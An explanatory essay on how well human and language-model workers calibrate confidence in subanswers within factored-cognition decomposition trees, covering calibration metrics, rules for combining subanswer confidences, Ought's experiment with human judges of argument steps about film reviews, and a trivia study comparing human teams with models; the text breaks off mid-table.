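# Calibration of the confidence that human and language-model workers report on subanswers

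## Decomposition trees and the measurement of confidence

Factored cognition is the study of whether many workers, each doing a small task and knowing little about the rest, can together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. The workers may be people or language models. One of them receives a hard question and splits it into subquestions. Others answer those or split them further, and pass their answers back up until the first worker can reply. This structure is called a decomposition tree. The final reply depends on the subanswers that reach the top, and some of those will be wrong, so it matters whether a worker can tell the one above how far to trust an answer. A worker is calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

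Much of the early work came from Ought, a nonprofit research organization. Its project overview, *Factored Cognition*, starts from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. They can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each by their own clock but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Every copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The problem is to determine which questions this tree of workers can answer, and whether any stay out of reach however large the tree grows.

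A much smaller tree shows where confidence matters. Suppose a school wants to know how much it will spend on paint to redecorate its classrooms. The worker at the root asks four subquestions: how many classrooms there are, how much wall each one has, how much wall a gallon of paint covers, and what a gallon costs. The answers are 20 rooms, 900 square feet, 360 square feet and $40, so the school needs 50 gallons for 18,000 square feet of wall, at a total of $2,000. The worker who gets the wall question may split it again into the distance around a room (100 feet) and its height (9 feet). If the worker who looks up the height reads it off the gymnasium drawing and reports 12 feet, the worker above returns 1,200 square feet and the school budgets $2,667. The root worker has never seen the drawings and 1,200 looks reasonable, so the mistake goes into the total unless a warning comes with the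 number.

The root worker sees little by design. In a May 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described each node as a workspace in which one person gets a question, a scratchpad, a budget to divide among subquestions, and perhaps 15 minutes. From other workspaces, the person receives only the question and the answers to its subquestions. An answer may contain pointers to longer documents, but any doubt the worker has is lost unless the answer includes it.

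AI oversight researchers took up such trees because they open reasoning to inspection. Training a system on outcomes alone hides how it reaches them, but when a system is built from short recorded steps, a person can approve or reject each one. Stuhlmüller presented factored cognition as part of iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building capable AI that stays under human control. In iterated amplification, a person with many assistants answers questions, a fast model learns to imitate the whole group, and copies of that model serve as the assistants in the next round. Owain Evans said the purpose of Ought's experiments with people was to learn whether amplification could work, and also debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue before a judge. For the first of these experiments, Ought (2018) reported seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. Language models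 later replaced people in answering the questions at the nodes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* describes a method called factored decomposition, in which a model answers every subquestion in a fresh context. This makes it harder for the model to rely on clues in the original question without admitting it.

Stuhlmüller argued in his talk that automated workers acting in sequence need to be well calibrated about when their actions are appropriate, because even a low rate of false positives can cascade. The research group EleutherAI saw errors accumulate in this way with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When the model worked through nested arithmetic step by step, its accuracy fell from 66% at one level of nesting to 39% at two and 17% at three. Decomposition still helped a great deal, since the same model scored 15% at one level and under 2%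 at three when it answered directly.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

To measure a worker's confidence, an experimenter needs a confidence figure $c_i$ between 0 and 1 for every subanswer, and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 if the subanswer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The marks can be harder to get, because someone has to check the answer, for example by measuring the classroom. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in their survey of multi-step systems, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, name missing marks for intermediate steps as a persistent obstacle.

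The simplest measure is overconfidence, the mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their favored answer and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 points. This average hides some of the miscalibration, because the models were overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on science trivia, and these errors partly cancel.

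Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of the canceling. The experimenter sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence within each bin, drops its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins plus one for answers given with complete certainty. Lin and colleagues point out that the number and placement of the bins can change which of two methods scores better. ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence is too high or too low, so overconfidence needs to be reported with it.

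The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Workers get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. ECE gives them a weaker incentive to do so. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can push ECE toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

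That trick shows that calibration does not capture discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

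Suppose two workers each return 100 subanswers, 80 of them right. The first reports 80% confidence in every subanswer. The second reports 100% on 60 subanswers, all of which are right, and 50% on the other 40, of which 20 are right. Both workers are perfectly calibrated, but the first worker's reports don't help the parent find the 20 mistakes. If the parent can recheck only 40 subanswers, it has to pick the first worker's at random and will catch 8 mistakes on average. With the second worker, it can recheck the 40 doubtful subanswers and catch all 20.

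| What the worker reports (80% right in every case) | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 100% on six in ten, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 95% every time | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The Brier score is a constant set by overall accuracy, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones. For workers who are right 80% of the time, the constant is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The worker who says 100% or 50% gets a credit of 0.06. The worker who always says 95% gets a penalty of 0.15², or about 0.02.

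The bottom row comes from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). A worker who reports 100% confidence when right and 99% when wrong is badly overconfident but discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers. A parent that takes these numbers at face value will accept every answer, but one that has checked some of the worker's past answers can learn that 99% means "wrong". Past answers can correct a bad scale because they show the parent how to map each reported number to a more accurate one. If a worker always reports 80%, no such mapping can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

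Real workers fall well short of perfect discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published AUROC values for language models on factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by dropping the least confident answers would also discard 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These figures come from single questions and one simulated spread of confidence, but a parent node that discards doubtful subanswers faces the same tradeoff. Comparing workers by AUROC also requires care. Servajean and Servajean show that the score depends partly on how good a worker is at the task itself, so a worker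 with a higher AUROC may simply know more, rather than be a better judge of its own answers.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Studies measure the confidence $c_i$ in three ways. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the worker gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Token probability is the product of the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens of its own answer, often adjusted for length. Sample agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same question that give the same result. For free text, this requires a way to decide when two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a related measure, gauges how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

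People can supply the first of these directly, and the third if several people answer the same question. The second is available only for models, and only when the operator can access the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the sources are not interchangeable, since one model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) scores stated confidence and sample agreement by AUROC alone because neither is reliably on a probability scale: the numbers models state are often inaccurate, and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. The lack of a probability scale matters little for ranking subanswers, but it becomes a problem when a parent does arithmetic with the numbers.

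### Four subanswers that must all be right

Suppose a school district runs the paint tree for each of its 100 schools. Leaving aside mistakes that happen to cancel, the bill for a school is right only if all four subanswers are right. Every worker states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time.

The obvious way to combine the figures is the product rule, which multiplies the confidences of all the parts that must be right. The parent computes 0.95⁴ = 0.81, and the district expects about 81 sound estimates. If the workers' mistakes are independent, the true figure is 0.80⁴ = 0.41. The excess of 0.15 on each subanswer grows to 0.40 at the root, where the parent's figure is about twice the true one.

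More levels make this worse. If each of the four subquestions splits into four more, with the same workers at the leaves and no mistakes in combining, the confidence computed at the root is 0.44, while the true probability of a correct answer is 0.03. Even if each step succeeds with probability 0.99, a failure is more likely than not in a chain of 69 or more steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates. The paper calls this only a baseline, because a system that notices a mistake can recover from it, and because mistakes may not be independent.

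Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it leaves a wide range. Each of the four workers goes wrong on 20 schools. If all four go wrong on the same 20, the other 80 estimates are right. If no two ever go wrong on the same school, the mistakes spread over 80 schools and only 20 estimates survive. So the truth can lie anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. In general, when $m$ parts must all be right and part $i$ is right with probability $p_i$,

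$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i-(m-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{all right})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and narrowing them requires some knowledge of how the mistakes depend on one another. The lower bound soon becomes useless as parts are added. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that it reaches zero for four parts at 0.75 each. In the paint tree, a fifth subquestion at 0.80 would bring it to zero.

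So perfect calibration of every worker would still not tell the parent how often the root is right. Lin and colleagues prove the point with a coin. Two steps each succeed when the same fair coin lands heads, so a worker who says 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated. The product is 25%, yet both steps succeed half the time. Let the second step succeed on tails instead, and the product is still 25% while the chance that both succeed is zero. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ the exact figure is

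$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Multiplication becomes exact again if each factor is the chance that a part is right *given that the earlier parts are right*. A worker in an isolated workspace can hardly report that figure, since it does not see the other parts. The isolation that makes each step easy to inspect also keeps this information out of the tree.

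Copies of one language model tend to fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one model handed its work to a second, which was sometimes a copy of the first and sometimes a different model. With two copies, both failed in 90.0% of the cases where at least one did. Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the link between their failures. The 90.0% figure may not apply to the paint tree, because the worker who counts rooms hands nothing to the worker who prices paint. Lin and colleagues measured the link between steps directly and found it in only one of four conditions with chained questions. In that condition the reasoning shared a context, and the link was small. It was clearer in ALFWorld, a simulated household where each action builds on the last.

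Where mistakes coincide, the paint tree's accuracy rises from 0.41 toward 0.80, and the product of the true accuracies underestimates it. The parent's 0.81 is still too high, since it exceeds even the 0.80 ceiling. Lin and colleagues conclude that coinciding mistakes cannot by themselves explain a large overestimate at the end of a chain, so anyone who finds one should look at the confidence of the individual steps. Coinciding mistakes are a serious problem when the parent uses a second worker as a check. Two independent workers who are each wrong 0.20 of the time are both wrong 0.04 of the time. If they always fail together, both are wrong 0.20 of the time, so the second worker adds no protection.

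The main alternative to multiplying is the weakest-link rule, under which a tree is only as credible as its least credible step. The philosopher John Pollock defended a version of this rule for arguments in general in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). He held that, when no other arguments bear on it, a conclusion is as well justified as the weakest of its premises and the reasons that connect them. Ought (2020) used a yes-or-no version in its movie-review experiment, where a claim was rejected if judges found any step unlikely to be valid.

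| How the parent combines four subanswers | From the stated 0.95 | From the true 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (also the upper bound) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Lower bound | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Treated as a probability, the weakest link is the upper bound, so it is correct only when mistakes overlap as much as possible and otherwise overstates the tree's reliability. Its advantage is that a parent needs only the order of the confidences to find the minimum. A worker who inflates every figure by the same amount therefore doesn't affect the choice of what to recheck, and a long tree doesn't get a very low confidence merely because it is long. The bottom row of the table shows that cautious arithmetic can fail to correct for overconfidence. With the stated confidences, the most pessimistic rule available gives the district at least 80 sound estimates, but with the true ones,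 80 is the most it can get.

Neither rule helps much if all four subanswers have the same reported confidence. Suppose instead that three workers are right 0.95 of the time and the one who measures walls only 0.35, which keeps the average at 0.80, and that each reports their accuracy as their confidence. If their mistakes are independent, the root is right 0.30 of the time, compared with 0.41 when all four are at 0.80. But the parent can now tell which subanswer to recheck. If one recheck raises the accuracy of the wall measurement to 0.95, the root rises to 0.81. The same recheck on one of four subanswers at 0.80 would raise the root to only 0.49.

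### The cost of too much doubt

Workers can also be underconfident. Suppose the district's figures were reversed, so that every worker is right with probability 0.95 but states 0.80. Assuming independence as before, the product rule now gives 0.41 for estimates that are right with probability 0.81. A district that redoes every estimate below 0.75 sends out all 400 subquestions again, which confirms 380 correct subanswers and finds 20 mistakes. If each recheck opens four further subquestions, that adds 1,600 subquestions, and in a scheme like Stuhlmüller's they use up budget that could have gone to other branches of the tree.

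Michael and colleagues give some reason to expect this in practice. Their models showed the hard–easy effect long known in people: they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of a task about human lifespans, they stated 34.2% confidence when the true figure was 9.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all of them were underconfident. The study used single questions, but decomposition is meant to turn a hard question into easy ones. If the effect holds inside a tree, the parent will use its rechecks on easy subanswers that were right and let through the answer to the one hard subquestion that nobody managed to split.

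## Ought's experiment with human judges of single argument steps

In January 2020, William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published an experiment in which people judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and gave a credence, a probability from 0 to 100% that the claim in that step was true. A fixed rule then combined the credences into a verdict on the whole argument. The judges also wrote short explanations, but the rule didn't use them, so the verdict depended on how well the judges could express their doubt as a number.

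Ought scaled this design back from a more ambitious one. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes games in which a judge had to choose between the answers of two experts, one honest and one trying to deceive. The experts had read a whole review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which started another game of the same kind with a new judge. One tree of these games ran for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without a decision at the root. Participants also misread questions and texts, and a single mistake could let the deceptive expert win. Ought concluded that several people should do each piece of work and vote on it, and that it should test shallow trees before deep ones.

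### The trees and their judges

For each tree, an expert read a review from the critic Roger Ebert's website and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. In either case, the expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals, which could only be quotes, to show that a claim lacked support or that a supporting quote was misleading out of context.

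Every tree had versions at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim and quotes supported each subclaim, so there were two kinds of step. Judges of a subclaim said how likely it was given the quotes, while judges of the root claim said how likely it was *assuming that all of its subclaims were true*.

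Ought built 51 trees from 51 reviews and analyzed the 49 that had at least four judges on every step, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The judges gave 2,722 credences: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The trees had 207 steps in total at depth 2, so the average tree had about four steps and 32 credences at that depth. Each judge saw little evidence. At depth 1, a judge saw 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals, out of a review that could be 5,000 characters long.

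### From credences to a verdict

The procedure has two settings, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile picks one figure to stand for all the judges of a step. If that figure is above the threshold, the step counts as valid. The weakest-link rule does the rest, since the root claim passes only if every step is valid. Writing $Q_p(s)$ for the $p$-th percentile of the credences at step $s$, and $t$ for the threshold,

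$$\text{the root claim passes} \iff \min_{s}\, Q_p(s) > t$$

Suppose six judges give one step credences of 15, 55, 70, 75, 85 and 90%, and the settings are the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. The six credences have five gaps between them, so the 25th percentile is 1.25 gaps from the bottom. That is a quarter of the way from 55% to 70%, or 58.75%. This is above the threshold, so the step counts as valid.

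Other settings give different results for the same six judges. The 1st percentile is 17%, just above the lowest credence, so the step fails even with a threshold as low as 29%. The 50th percentile, or median, is 72.5%, so the step also fails with a threshold of 75%. The mean is 65%. The most doubtful judge can nearly veto a step when the percentile is low, but has little effect on the median.

### Results at each depth

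Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, and next about recall, the share of true claims that are accepted. After collecting the data, it searched at each depth for the settings that gave the highest recall with precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 (claim alone) | Depth 1 (claim and quotes) | Depth 2 (subclaims and quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
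| True claims that passed | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims that passed | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The counts at depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.)

The depth-0 column works as a control. Without evidence, the judges' median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right. Although they knew nothing useful, the search still found settings with perfect precision and an accuracy slightly above the 0.51 that comes from rejecting every claim. Some of the success at the other depths must therefore come from the search too.

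Judges who saw only fragments of an argument do seem to have caught some bad arguments, so the result is probably not all chance. At depth 2, 11 claims passed, and 10 of them were true. If passing had nothing to do with truth, a result at least that lopsided would turn up about twice in a thousand tries. That figure assumes the settings were fixed in advance, but Ought picked the best of many, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

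The data don't show that depth 2 is more accurate than depth 1. The procedure classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1. The deeper trees also had advantages unrelated to decomposition. They used over four times as many credences, and the judges of their root claims could see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for judges at depth 1.

The settings matter a great deal. Ought reports three pairs for the same depth-2 credences:

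| Percentile and threshold | True claims that passed (of 24) | False claims that passed (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The counts in this table follow from the published ratios. For the middle row, Ought reports in its discussion 9 false positives (false claims that passed) and 12 false negatives (true claims that failed). The ratios fit 8 false positives, and a tree that landed exactly on the threshold could explain the difference. Either way, about a third of the false claims passed under a reasonable-sounding rule, which required three quarters of the judges to find each step more likely true than not.

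### Wide disagreement and a lean toward belief

Ought had expected that using several judges per step would smooth out occasional mistakes, but the judges differed widely about whether the same claim was likely to be true on the same evidence. On average they gave true claims higher credences than false ones, but their mean credence was usually above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to every judge, but the judges never all found a false claim obviously false.

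If most judges believe a false claim and one or two notice what is wrong with it, averaging hides the low credences of those who noticed. This would explain why a low percentile did better than the mean, which Ought notes would have let more false claims through. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of the judges' credences, nine trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true root claim.

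If the judges had only inflated every credence by the same amount, a higher threshold would have corrected for it. The third row of the table shows a similar correction, using the median with a threshold of 75%. It passed fewer true claims and more false ones than the 1st percentile did. One row is weak evidence, but it suggests that the median judge was poor at telling good steps from bad ones.

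Under the veto, 14 of the 24 true claims failed at the best depth-2 setting, where one very low credence among 32 was usually enough to fail a tree. The setting also depends on the number of judges, because the lowest of twelve answers about a step tends to be lower than the lowest of four. Ought did not hold the number of judges constant, so the 23% threshold is meaningful only for this collection of trees and judges.

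Language models acting as judges also tend to accept what they are judging. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models, the newest from 2025, check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting any item that at least four models rejected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items. Choosing the threshold of four required feedback that people had already labeled, just as Ought needed known answers to choose its percentile.

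A veto works only if at least one judge dissents. Ought's judges often did, but repeated votes from one model may hardly differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model. With such a jury, the 1st percentile and the median would be nearly the same.

### How missing context makes a reasonable credence wrong

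Not every high credence for a false claim was a failure of judgment. Many of the false claims had a short quote in their favor that was good evidence taken alone and worthless in context. With $S$ for the claim, $q$ for the quote and $t$ for the full text of the review, Ought describes these cases as

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

It gives the example of a claim that a film features a group of high-school activists. Two quotes support this, one about activists who are "rich kids angry at their parents" and one about "slumming brats". A judge who reads only these might well answer 60% or more.

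Both phrases come from Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East*, a 2013 film about an anarchist cell that takes revenge on corporations. The full review makes clear that the members are adults. The heroine is a former FBI agent who infiltrates the group, and its medic is a Stanford-trained former aid worker. "Kids" and "brats" are insults for immature adults. In the full sentence containing the first quote, Vishnevetsky also presents the rich kids as a cliché about activists that the film resorts to. A rebuttal could have quoted the phrase about the medic, but that phrase shows only that one member is past school age. The rest of the evidence is spread over several paragraphs and would not fit in a 200-character quote.

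The judge's 60% here is a sound estimate of how likely the claim is given only the quoted words. Under the rule applied to the judge's answer, the figure is then used as the probability of the claim itself. The two probabilities can differ when the review contains relevant information that the quote leaves out. More careful judges would not help, because they would not see that information either.

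The way the experts found their quotes widens the gap. Suppose a judge starts at 50%, and a passage of this kind turns up by chance three times as often when a claim is true as when it is false. Finding one by chance should raise the judge's credence to 75%. But here an expert who had to argue for the claim searched for the passage. If a search through 5,000 characters finds an equally persuasive quote as often for false claims as for true ones, the quote is no evidence, and the judge should stay at 50%. Judges who treat a hand-picked quote as a typical one will lean toward belief, as Ought's judges did.

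Later work on automated fact-checking ran into the same problem. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. By that test, the activists' ages clearly matter. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls evidence an "undercutter" if it supports a claim locally but context defeats that support. Its fix for claims split into parts is to rescore each retrieved passage against the full claim, but this doesn't solve the problem of undercutters because the checker still doesn't have the decisive context.

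However, ambiguous or figurative quotes contributed to only three of the nine false positives. In eight, the judges overlooked that key evidence was absent, and in eight the steps were too complex. These counts overlap because most trees had several causes. One root claim was that a reviewer was glad that a movie's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its four subclaims covered the movie's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that the movie was spreading. None of them establishes that the reviewer was glad about the *political statement*, and the reviewer instead welcomed the spread of the movie's artistic view of history. The judges could have noticed this gap from what they were shown. The second expert could not point it out, because a rebuttal had to be a quote and a quote could not show that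 evidence was missing.

Lost context also led judges to doubt true claims. For six of the 12 false negatives, the evidence in the review was indirect or ambiguous. A critic may show admiration for a film through two paragraphs of description without directly praising it. Any short quote from those paragraphs looks like weak support, so a judge can reasonably give a true claim low credence.

### Do people and models notice that context is missing?

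A judge who knew that information was missing could report less confidence. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people notice such gaps and adjust for them. Their 1,261 participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments. They rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, and were more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with 0.65. When some of them read the other side's arguments, their confidence fell to 0.67.

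The recommendation had no correct answer, so these numbers measure confidence rather than calibration, and the comparison of confidence was exploratory. The participants also had no reason to suspect that there was a second half. Ought's judges knew they were working from quotes and could read rebuttals, which should have made them warier, but their credences for false claims suggest that they were still not wary enough.

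Whether language models recognize that evidence is insufficient depends on how obvious the gap is. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave two model judges 300 claims with the relevant evidence removed, leaving only material that belonged to other claims. The smaller model reached a verdict on 43 claims and the larger on 21, so both usually recognized that they lacked relevant evidence. Models appear to have more trouble when the evidence is on topic but incomplete. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models given an inadequate passage often answered wrongly instead of abstaining, and suggests that having any passage at all may raise their confidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges underuse verdicts such as "conflicting" and "not enough information" even when their instructions allow them. The quotes about rich kids and brats are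 also on topic but incomplete.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) warned five models that 500 medical questions might be missing clinical details. The models' accuracy hardly changed, and most stayed overconfident, though GPT-5 was slightly underconfident. The questions in fact still contained every detail, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of lost context. In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". Some models kept choosing wrong options with high confidence, but this test also left the facts of the case intact.

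### What the data can support

Ought lists many of the experiment's flaws in an appendix. The expert who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. These experts were employees who knew the experiment's purpose. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Some people judged several steps of the same tree, so their mistakes may have been correlated, although the team excluded judgments from anyone who reported having seen too much.

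The definition of truth is a more serious concern for studying confidence. Ought counted a claim as true or false if an expert was at least 90% sure of it. On review, Ought found that the root claim was not necessarily false in three of the nine false positives, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the 12 false negatives. The labels may therefore partly explain 8 of the 21 apparent errors. A judge who gave such a claim a 60% chance of being true could be better calibrated than an expert who gave it 10%.

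Neither the article nor its appendix has a calibration curve, which would plot how often claims were true at each level of credence. Ought released the full dataset, including every credence and explanation, so others could draw one, but they should not use all the credences. Judges who rated a root claim at depth 2 assumed that its subclaims were true, so 90% may be a good answer even though the root claim is false, if one of the subclaims is false too. The chart behind the finding that judges lean toward belief includes these conditional answers, so the lean may be somewhat smaller than it appears. The cleanest test would use the 344 credences from depth 1, where judges rated the root claim directly from the quotes.

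Ought ended the experiments in late 2019, before the article appeared, and then built software for forecasters (Ought, 2020). Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still lists factored evaluation, the checking of answers by decomposition, among "yet unproven approaches". Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the same trees with language models as judges. The most similar system may be the one in *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), in which a model writes a tree of supporting and attacking arguments around a claim and a model also scores them. Anyone who reruns the trees will need to repeat the depth-0 control first, because a model may have read the reviews and so may not start out, as people did, with no idea whether the claims are true.

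## Human teams and language models on the same questions

Ought's judges never worked alongside language models, so we can't use their credences to compare how well people and models report doubt. In several later studies, people and models answered the same questions, but in all of them each question stood alone and nobody combined the answers. These studies therefore measure how well workers judge their own answers outside a tree of subquestions.

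Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, compared human teams with language models in a trivia tournament. A moderator reads a question of about five sentences, with clues that get easier, and either team can interrupt with a buzzer to answer. A right answer earns 10 points, while a wrong one loses 5 and lets the other team hear the remaining clues. One question opens with an artist who cloned part of a man's body from a relative's genetic samples, and ends by asking for a Dutch artist's self-portraits with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, interrupted during the second sentence with "Rodin statues". The human team waited until the last sentence and correctly named Van Gogh's self-portraits.

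The tournament used 243 such questions. Over three competitions, 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B) played 93 matches, 55 of them between a human team and a model.

### What a buzz reveals

A team that waits will hear easier clues but may lose the question to its opponent. If no more clues were coming, answering would gain points on average at any confidence $p$ above one third, because $10p - 5(1-p)$ is then positive. The prospect of easier clues raises this threshold, and a fast opponent lowers it. A buzz therefore marks the clue at which a team's confidence crossed its threshold, and the team loses points if it has misjudged. But a buzz is only a yes-or-no signal, and the threshold changes with the opponent and the score.

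Sung and colleagues worked out in advance when each model would buzz. After each clue, they asked the model for its best guess and added up the logarithms of the guess's token probabilities. A GPT model buzzed once this sum rose above −0.03, which means a combined token probability above about 97% for the whole answer ($e^{-0.03} \approx 0.97$). The threshold for Mistral was −0.05. The researchers took these thresholds from a 2023 event where expert players faced ChatGPT, aiming to give a model the best chance of buzzing correctly before the average player.

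Fifteen players also wrote down a guess after every clue and marked whether they would buzz, which separated their knowledge from their confidence. The best models were more accurate than the bottom three quarters of these players for most of a question, while the top quarter beat the models. GPT-4o was right 9% of the time after a fifth of the clues, 32% after three fifths and 54% at the end.

The players were better than the models at deciding when to buzz. When their current guess was right, they were more than 50% likely to buzz on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. When their guess was wrong, they were usually less likely than the models to buzz. In the live matches, the models were most overconfident early on, when they had few clues, and GPT-4 was more overconfident than the others. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they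 knew it.

Sung and colleagues call this better calibration, but a yes-or-no signal can't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The buzzes do show that the players were better at discrimination, or telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The players had fewer wrong buzzes and more right ones than the models, whereas a stricter threshold would have reduced both kinds for the models.

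The questions were written to be hard for the models, though. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked, and were told to keep it wrong until the last two sentences. The researchers also encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses, so the writers caused some of the early overconfidence. The thresholds came from ordinary questions, and a token probability of 97% is a weaker sign of a correct answer on a question written to mislead. Even so, in every subject GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players, while GPT-4 had a worse one.

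### CalScore

Sung and colleagues also propose a score that penalizes a model most for confident mistakes at a stage when people don't yet know the answer. For clue $t$, let $g_t$ be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, let $c_t$ be its confidence, and let $h_t$ be the share of human teams that have already answered correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{CalScore} = 1 - r\bigl(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\bigr), \qquad r(x)=\frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)}$$

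where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the clues and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The function $r$ stretches the result to run from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. (The paper also gives a formula for $h_t$ as the share of human buzzes so far that were right, which is a different quantity.)

Take an invented question with four clues:

| Clue | Model's guess | $c_t$ | $h_t$ | $g_t c_t$ | $(1-h_t)\,g_t c_t$ |
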